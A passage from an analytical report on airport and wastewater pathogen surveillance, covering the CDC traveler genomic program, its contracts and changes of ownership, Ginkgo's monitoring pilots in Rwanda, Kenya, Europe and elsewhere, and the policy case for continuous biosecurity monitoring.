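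Most of California's samples were lost between the airport and the laboratory, and Foote and colleagues conclude that collecting them in the terminal would have worked much better. The CDC's partners had a similar problem with take-home saliva kits in the pilot. Appiah and colleagues had results for 3,804 saliva samples from 28,656 volunteers, and the program stopped using the kits in 2022. California told people whether they were infected so they could isolate, but the CDC's volunteers get no result. Foote and colleagues think that giving results might persuade more people to take part and allow local health departments to respond.

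The number of sequences decides how rare a variant can be and still turn up. If a share v of infected travelers carry it, and the laboratory sequences n infections chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − v)^n

Foote and colleagues estimate that California would have had about 30 sequences a month if everyone had completed the tests. A variant would then have needed to make up about 10% of travelers' infections for a 95% chance of detection. With the ten sequences the state obtained over the whole pilot, that threshold is about 26%. If 2% of the CDC program's 7,249 weekly volunteers were infected, as in the first Omicron winter, and every infection gave a usable genome, the program would have about 145 sequences a week and a threshold of about 2%.

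That estimate is optimistic, because the volunteers are not a random sample. In the 2021–22 data, 99.4% said they were vaccinated, and their median age was 42. People who feel ill may also be more or less likely than others to take part. The program reaches less than 0.4% of international arrivals, based on 7,249 volunteers a week and Reese's figure of more than 100 million arrivals a year.

These biases would be serious if the CDC were estimating how common a disease is. They matter less for early detection, since a single infected volunteer is enough. The CDC also chooses flights partly by region and by how little sequencing a country publishes, so the sample leans toward places where unexpected findings are more likely. Some evidence suggests that the results also follow real trends. In April 2022, the share of positive pools on flights from South Africa rose along with the country's case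 rates reported by the World Health Organization.

A more serious limitation is that the program mostly detects pathogens it specifically tests for. Until August 2024, the methods that Friedman and colleagues list did not include metagenomic sequencing, so the program could easily have missed a pathogen as new as the coronavirus was in 2019, unless it resembled one on the test panel.

Most of the published evaluations also come from people with a stake in the program. Morfino worked for Ginkgo, Ezra Ernst is XWELL's chief executive, and many of Appiah's co-authors held stock in one of the two companies. The BA.3.2 paper has no authors from either company, but Reese co-wrote it. Friedman and colleagues respond to distrust of private partners by recommending openness about the concerns, ethical oversight and long-term commitments, but they cite their own program as a good example, which is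 not independent evidence. The CDC's publication of the sequences is a better safeguard, because anyone can check the lead times against the dates when variants first appeared in the databases. Readers still have to watch how the comparison is worded, as with BA.2 and BA.3.

Detecting a variant early is useful only if someone acts on it. The best example so far is influenza. In summer 2025, the program published the first two sequences of subclade K, a new branch of the H3N2 flu virus, seven days before anyone else. According to Reese, the CDC then watched for cases at home, told health departments and doctors to expect them, and got virus samples to laboratories sooner. Those laboratories could check whether existing tests, drugs and vaccines still worked. The benefit is plausible, but this is the program leader's own account, and nobody has measured whether patients fared better.

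After finding the coronavirus variant BA.2.86, the CDC alerted Japan but could not grow the virus from the sample. It did grow another variant, BA.3.2, and shared it with other researchers, months before the variant turned up in American patients. The program has also helped to evaluate policy. The partners later found that requiring a negative test before departure had halved the share of travelers who tested positive on arrival in 2022.

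### The contract and its new owners

The CDC renewed the partnership in August 2022 with a contract worth about $16 million, which could grow to more than $61 million if the agency used all its options, according to AirportXNews. Ginkgo said in 2024 that the expansion to Miami and Chicago would double the CDC's investment. The full value of the current contract is not public, but XWELL's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to June, discloses that company's part, a three-year contract from February 2025 with a base value of $22.2 million. Amendments in 2026 funded new sites and extra testing, and raised the maximum to about $28.6 million.

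XWELL calls its remaining work the Ginkgo contract, so it is probably Ginkgo's subcontractor. The work has become quite profitable. In the first half of 2026, XWELL's testing division made an operating profit of $2.6 million on revenue of $4.4 million, before the parent company's overheads.

In September 2024, Ginkgo also won a five-year CDC contract for surge testing and data sharing. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a ceiling of $118 million and existing orders worth up to $54.6 million, of which the CDC had committed $6.9 million. The listing does not link those orders to the airports, so they cannot be used to estimate the value of the airport program.

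Perimeter very likely runs Ginkgo's part of the program now, because it bought the subsidiary that held nearly all of the biosecurity business. A company normally keeps its federal contracts when its shares are sold. But the surge-testing contract is in the name of Ginkgo Bioworks, and if the airport contract is too, either the CDC would have to approve a transfer or Perimeter would have to work under Ginkgo. Neither the CDC nor the companies have announced which arrangement applies, and XWELL still named Ginkgo as its partner in its report for the quarter after the sale.

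XWELL is also leaving the program. In July 2026, it agreed to sell its airport spas and its testing division to Express Wellness Group for about $13 million. The sale needed shareholders' approval, and XWELL expected to complete it by the end of the year. If the sale goes through, both companies that built the program with the CDC will have handed their work to new owners within nine months.

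## Monitoring abroad and the case for permanent infrastructure

Ginkgo began offering airport monitoring to other governments in 2022, while the US program was still growing. It hoped to connect airports, farms and sewers in many countries into one early-warning network. Many of the agreements were memorandums of understanding, which describe what two parties hope to do together but usually don't commit either to pay for it. The fullest records come from Rwanda and Kenya.

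### Kigali airport

Ginkgo's first agreement in Rwanda was with the government's investment agency. Rwanda Development Board (2022) announced it in August 2022 as a plan to support health institutions and develop the region's biotechnology industry. In February 2023, the New Times article *Rwanda, US tech firm ink deal to enhance biosecurity capabilities* reported a specific project, a one-year program at Kigali International Airport. Ginkgo and the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the national health agency, planned to look for coronavirus variants in aircraft wastewater and in nasal swabs from anonymous volunteers.

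Rwanda's Ministry of Health announced in *Rwanda, US biotech firm partner to promote global health security* that the Rwandan agency would help collect, test and sequence the samples. Ginkgo would supply materials, training, logistics and software, and help interpret the results. In the announcement, the ministry did not say who would pay.

The results appeared in November 2025 in *SARS-CoV-2 Detection in International Travelers Through Wastewater-Based Epidemiology*, by Edson, Rutayisire and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for the Rwandan agency. Between May and December 2023, staff collected 630 wastewater samples, 60% of them from flights from Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. About 21% of the tested samples (132) contained the virus. The laboratory sequenced 33 of these and matched ten to known variants, all descended from Omicron.

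At JFK a year earlier, 81% of aircraft samples had been positive. Infection rates may have been lower in 2023, or the Kigali method may have been less sensitive. The team had hoped to compare wastewater with travelers' swabs on every flight but could not, so the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The missing comparisons also weaken the study's conclusion that the method is highly sensitive.

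Edson and colleagues suggest that some of the other 23 sequences could be new variants. But a sequence can also lack a match because aircraft sewage mixed viruses from several passengers, the genetic material was damaged, or the reference list was outdated. Some of the paper's totals are also inconsistent. It gives 603 samples as successfully tested but calculates the positive rate from 617, which barely changes the rate. It also reports positive samples from eleven countries after collecting samples from nine, which makes the country results hard to trust.

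The Rwanda Biomedical Centre holds the data, and researchers must ask for access. The Centre may have used the findings at the time, but the paper came out almost two years after the last sample, so other countries got much less warning from Kigali than they could get from the CDC's weekly publication of its airport data. The study had no external funding, and the paper acknowledges Ginkgo only for training in sampling and data analysis. It leaves unclear who paid for the materials and software that Ginkgo had promised. According to the paper, a lack of money could prevent the program from expanding.

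### Nairobi's sewers

Testing city wastewater covers people who never fly, and sampling different sewer lines can show which districts have a problem. In August 2023, Ginkgo signed a memorandum with the International Livestock Research Institute (ILRI), a Nairobi nonprofit. CGIAR (2023), the agricultural research network to which ILRI belongs, announced that the partners would look for diseases that start in animals, beginning by testing Nairobi's wastewater for important pathogens and antibiotic-resistance genes. ILRI's *New collaboration on pathogen surveillance announced by CGIAR and Concentric by Ginkgo* adds that the partners hoped to expand to other Kenyan cities. Data "could be shared" with national and international organizations, but the announcement did not specify who would own the data or pay for the work.

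*Wastewater Metagenomic Surveillance Reveals Socioeconomic Patterns of Pathogen Diversity and Antimicrobial Resistance* (Mware, Kibet-Rono and colleagues, 2026) closely matches those aims. Its authors come from ILRI, Africa CDC (the African Union's public health agency) and Stellenbosch University, not Ginkgo. The study shares a city and method with the 2023 pilot, but this does not prove that it grew out of the pilot.

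The team sequenced bacteria in sewage from low-, middle- and high-income districts and from the Dandora treatment plant, where several sewer lines meet. It found 207 resistance genes, covering 11 classes of antibiotics, and genetic material from the bacteria that cause cholera and tuberculosis. District income explained about 10–14% of the variation in resistance genes, mostly because middle-income districts differed from the rest. The study shows that metagenomic monitoring can work in Nairobi's sewers. Pathogen levels rose and fell over time, but Mware and colleagues leave it to later research to check whether those changes come before outbreaks, so the study does not yet show that monitoring gives early warning.

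ILRI has continued this work with other support. Its *Biological Waste Surveillance* describes metagenomic monitoring with local authorities in Kisumu and Mombasa. The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenyan researcher secures Sh187.6 million for AI‑powered disease early‑warning system* reports a $1.45 million Gates Foundation grant to ILRI's Samuel Oyola, who co-wrote the Nairobi study. The project will use AI to look for outbreaks in clinical data and wastewater from 30 urban areas.

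### Other agreements

The partnership with Africa CDC focused more on laboratories than on samples. Ginkgo Biosecurity's *Growing global biosecurity* described a three-year plan to assess African laboratories' automation and data analysis and then help them handle more work. Ceres Nanosciences, which makes particles that capture viruses from wastewater, announced that it and Concentric had set up laboratories in Africa and the Middle East, which received training and materials. The announcement did not name the countries.

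Ginkgo announced two plans in Qatar. It first signed a non-binding memorandum with First Serv, an investment company, to make Doha part of its network (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2022). In February 2024, Ginkgo agreed with Qatar's free zones authority and Doha Venture Capital to build an analysis center called CUBE-D. Ginkgo's headline used the word "launches", although the agreement was to build the center. MedEdge MEA's *Ginkgo Biosecurity launches pathogen monitoring center* (2024) describes plans to analyze data from airports, cities and farms in Qatar and partner countries, but gives no cost or opening date.

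Biomeme (2023), a testing company that took part in the Ukrainian project, announced in March that a wastewater pilot with Ukraine's Public Health Center had begun. Its targets included the coronavirus and influenza. Ginkgo Biosecurity's *Launching a collaboration with the Public Health Center* cites the war's damage to health services as a reason for the project. Neither announcement includes test results.

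Morfino and Madhav (2023), both of Ginkgo, described a European pilot in *Aircraft wastewater pathogen monitoring across the world*. Ginkgo and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre arranged sampling at six airports in five countries for two weeks in October 2023. A Hungarian public laboratory tested and sequenced the samples, and Ginkgo analyzed the sequences and reported the results to each country. The laboratory found the coronavirus in 21 of 23 samples, or 91% (the slides give 96%).

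One sample from a flight from the United Arab Emirates contained EG.5, an Omicron descendant. The Emirates had stopped reporting cases in May and had uploaded no sequences since February, so the sample filled a gap in the data. But many passengers change planes there, so the virus could have come from a traveler who had only passed through.

| Place | Partner | Planned work | Stage on record |
|---|---|---|---|
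| Rwanda | Rwanda Biomedical Centre | Aircraft wastewater, travelers' swabs | Results for 2023 |
| Five EU countries | Joint Research Centre | Airport and aircraft wastewater | Results of a two-week pilot |
| Kenya | ILRI | City wastewater | Agreement; later ILRI study without Ginkgo authors |
| Ukraine | Public Health Center | Wastewater | Launch of a pilot |
| Botswana | Health ministry | Wastewater, travelers' swabs | Announcement of a program |
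| Qatar | Free zones authority, Doha Venture Capital | Analysis center | Agreement to build |
| Australia | Agriculture Victoria Research | Antibiotic resistance on farms | Plan for an eight-week study |
| Madagascar, DR Congo, Panama | Government or national institute | Pathogen monitoring, training | Memorandums |

Ginkgo Bioworks announced the Botswana program in July 2023 and the Madagascar memorandum that September. Its *Empowering the DRC to form the foundation* describes the Congolese agreement, and TipRanks' *Ginkgo Bioworks, Government of Panama enter MOU* covers the memorandum with Panama.

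One European project has a clear public funder, but its purpose is to diagnose patients. In *We're partnering with HaDEA in an up to EUR24 million consortium project*, Ginkgo Biosecurity describes work on a bedside sequencing test for respiratory viruses. HaDEA is an EU agency that manages health funding, and the €24 million is the most the whole consortium can receive.

Perimeter claimed active programs in "more than 10" countries in 2026. The table covers 14 countries, so that number is plausible as a count of relationships, but the results in the table come from only six countries, five of which took part for just two weeks in 2023. While Ginkgo still owned the unit, Ginkgo Biosecurity spoke of more than a dozen countries "actively scoping and hosting" programs, which included countries still planning one. Perimeter's count may be stricter, but no one can check it unless Perimeter names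 the countries or customers.

### From public health to defense

McKnight set out much of the case for this network in World Climate Summit's *Exploring the Ways of Biotechnology to Enable Global Resilience* (2023), an interview before a health conference in Geneva. McKnight and colleagues have since developed the argument. They argue that biological risk is rising and that governments have treated preparedness as something for emergencies. They say detection must instead run continuously, so that analysts know what is normal and can spot a change. They also argue that private companies should build much of the system because they can develop technology and run it on a large scale, as they did with COVID-19 tests and vaccines.

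The language around this argument has changed more than the argument itself. In June 2022, Ginkgo Bioworks promised communities a "weather map" of biological data. The Kigali announcement described a "public health radar". In the 2023 interview, McKnight talked about vulnerable communities, fair access to testing and the need to earn people's trust. By 2026, Perimeter was calling biosecurity a "core pillar of modern defense" and listing national security agencies among its customers.

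The change began well before the sale. In 2024, the plans for CUBE-D covered deliberate attacks, and Ginkgo Bioworks later advertised its monitoring to "national security decision makers". Chartable's *Biosecurity*, an undated podcast summary from McKnight's time at Ginkgo, describes a discussion of "weaponized cell engineering". AI also became more prominent. McKnight did not mention it in the 2023 interview, and in the Qatar plans it was a tool for analyzing data. Perimeter presents AI as both a cause of rising risk and part of its product.

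Perimeter's pandemic sales have disappeared and defense investors now back it, so it would benefit from defense funding. It therefore has a commercial reason to use the new language, but the warning may still be true.

### Is the risk rising?

In the Nairobi announcement, McKnight said that spillover, the passage of a disease from animals to people, had caused over half of new epidemic diseases in recent decades. This is a good reason to monitor livestock and city sewage, but it doesn't show whether new diseases are becoming more common. To establish a trend, researchers need counts of spillovers over many years, adjusted for better testing, because laboratories now recognize outbreaks that doctors would once have missed.

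Ginkgo's staff have also modeled where a new outbreak might start and go unreported. Morfino and Madhav describe a model that scores countries on factors such as spillover risk, conflict, biological research and weak disease reporting. It then uses travel data to find airports that receive many passengers from the highest-scoring countries. Twenty hubs gave the best coverage. The model compares countries with one another, so it cannot show whether the overall danger is growing. As of November 2023, the team had not yet calculated how much sooner the network would detect an outbreak than existing systems would, which a government would need to know to judge how useful the network would be.

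People outside the company make a similar argument about AI. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, write that synthesizing a pathogen now costs less than $100,000 and that AI models outperform experts on laboratory troubleshooting tests. They expect AI to help attackers faster than defenders, because defense depends on physical equipment that takes longer to build. These are serious reasons to think that more people could attempt an attack, but they do not establish how likely one is, and troubleshooting is only part of the work an attacker would have to do.

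Even a large rise in risk would not necessarily favor Perimeter's product. Atanda (2026) points out in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it. Traveler monitoring would not solve that problem, because a sealed vial infects nobody and leaves no trace in aircraft wastewater. Edward You, a former FBI agent, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AI's uses in defense deserve at least as much attention as its dangers. Perimeter agrees that AI can help, but its launch announcement does not quantify how much its own AI improves detection.

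### Money between emergencies

Good evidence supports McKnight's complaint about emergency funding. American school testing shrank as the pandemic faded, and the number of coronavirus sequences fell worldwide. ILRI notes that many wastewater programs rely on donors or short-term government aid. Public laboratories have the same problem. *The Impact of a Pilot Wastewater-Based Surveillance Project in Africa*, from the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), calls continued donor investment essential.

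But governments do fund some monitoring in quieter times. The CDC has run its airport program for five years. Leon Barron writes in *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity* that dozens of countries have wastewater programs and that Britain's health security agency put £1.3 million into detecting more viruses. That sum is small for a national program, which suggests that small budgets are as much a problem as missing ones. Perimeter says governments are already shifting toward continuous detection, but any such shift had not yet helped its sales by early 2026.

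Nigeria is trying another way to fund monitoring. EconoTimes' *Nigeria Approves 20-Year Partnership for Airport Health System* (2026) reports that a private partner will finance it at five airports. The project has no known connection to Perimeter. A 20-year contract could last longer than several governments' interest in pandemics, but the partner will still need to recover its money, presumably from passengers, airlines or the state.

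### What a list of known pathogens can miss

Continuous sampling has a scientific advantage because it shows the normal range of pathogen levels. In Nairobi, levels changed from week to week even without a known outbreak, so a single high reading would have meant little. Karen Hogan, who managed Ginkgo's laboratory partnerships, compared biosecurity to a heartbeat that people should monitor "at all times", according to Ginkgo Biosecurity.

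The comparison with radar is less exact. Radar locates an aircraft within seconds, whether or not the operator has seen that model before. The US airport program takes more than a week to produce a sequence and looks mainly for pathogens on a list. According to Ginkgo Biosecurity, the partners tried a longer list in late 2023 and found several of the pathogens on it, including influenza, RSV and a bacterium that causes pneumonia. A longer list catches more familiar diseases, but it cannot include one that nobody has described. A PCR test might miss an engineered pathogen, or detect it without showing what someone had changed.

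Metagenomic sequencing doesn't require a list of pathogens chosen in advance, but it is less sensitive. The formula for finding a rare variant among travelers also gives the chance of reading at least one fragment of a pathogen's genetic material. If one fragment in 100 million comes from the pathogen, reading 100 million fragments at random gives a 63% chance of finding at least one from the pathogen, and reading about 300 million gives a 95% chance. One short fragment is rarely enough to identify a new virus, so a laboratory would have to read far more or wait until more people were infected. Morfino and Madhav also describe a compromise in which molecular probes pick out material from a large set of pathogens before sequencing. This improves sensitivity, but the laboratory must again decide in advance what to look for.

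Analysts then have to work out which unfamiliar sequences matter. Sewage contains many harmless microbes that are missing from the databases, and a dangerous species can have harmless relatives. Mware and colleagues list the anthrax bacterium among their findings, for example, but common soil bacteria share much of its genome, so a match needs a separate test before anyone raises an alarm. The team used PCR to check two other species, including the cholera bacterium, and the results broadly agreed with the sequencing. This suggests that laboratories need metagenomics to find unexpected pathogens, and targeted tests to confirm them and to track known ones cheaply.

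### Companies, public laboratories and the response

In the 2023 interview, McKnight acknowledged that companies had built COVID-19 vaccines and tests on years of publicly funded research. The argument for business involvement is that companies can turn such research into working systems faster. The US airport program is Ginkgo's best example, since it began with partners that already had airport access and laboratory contacts. Abroad, public institutions did more of the work. Rwanda's national laboratory tested the Kigali samples, and the Hungarian laboratory processed those from the European pilot. Ginkgo mostly contributed training, coordination and analysis.

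Public and nonprofit bodies can provide those services too. APHL's *How Kenya Built a Wastewater-based Surveillance System* describes a pilot at two Nairobi sites that helped the health ministry set up its own monitoring. Julie Chao reports in *Arming Burkina Faso scientists with new skills to fight dengue* that a nonprofit research center in San Francisco trained scientists from Burkina Faso in metagenomic analysis. Africa's main effort to expand sequencing began with money and technical help from the Gates Foundation and the US CDC, and equipment and training from two sequencing companies, according to Devex's *$100M genomic sequencing initiative launches in Africa*.

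Morfino and Madhav answer that a partnership with a company can start quickly, build local skills and keep laboratories ready for the next emergency. This is a reasonable argument for hiring a company to set up a system, especially where a ministry has few specialists, but a weaker one for depending permanently on one supplier. In their slides, they also call for clear rules on who owns samples and shares data. The Kigali and Nairobi announcements did not include such rules.

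Some public bodies strongly support wastewater monitoring. Ginkgo Biosecurity's *Wastewater surveillance poised to become an important component of global health security* quotes the European Commission's health emergency authority, which called the method "powerful, cost-effective, and timely". This endorsement applies to the method regardless of who runs it.

Perimeter also promises to shorten the time between detection and response, but it controls only part of that time. Governments decide whether to warn doctors, restrict travel or order vaccines. Scharfman and Strahle treat detection as one of four layers of defense, alongside delaying an attack, withstanding an outbreak and combating the disease. In 2023, McKnight similarly urged governments, companies and aid agencies to plan their responses together before an emergency. Rwanda has tried to do this. Gavi's *Lessons from Rwanda* describes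 partnerships that link the airport monitoring to vaccine developers and aim to have a safe vaccine within 100 days of detecting a new pathogen. The coronavirus samples from Kigali were not a test of that plan, because vaccines against the virus already existed.
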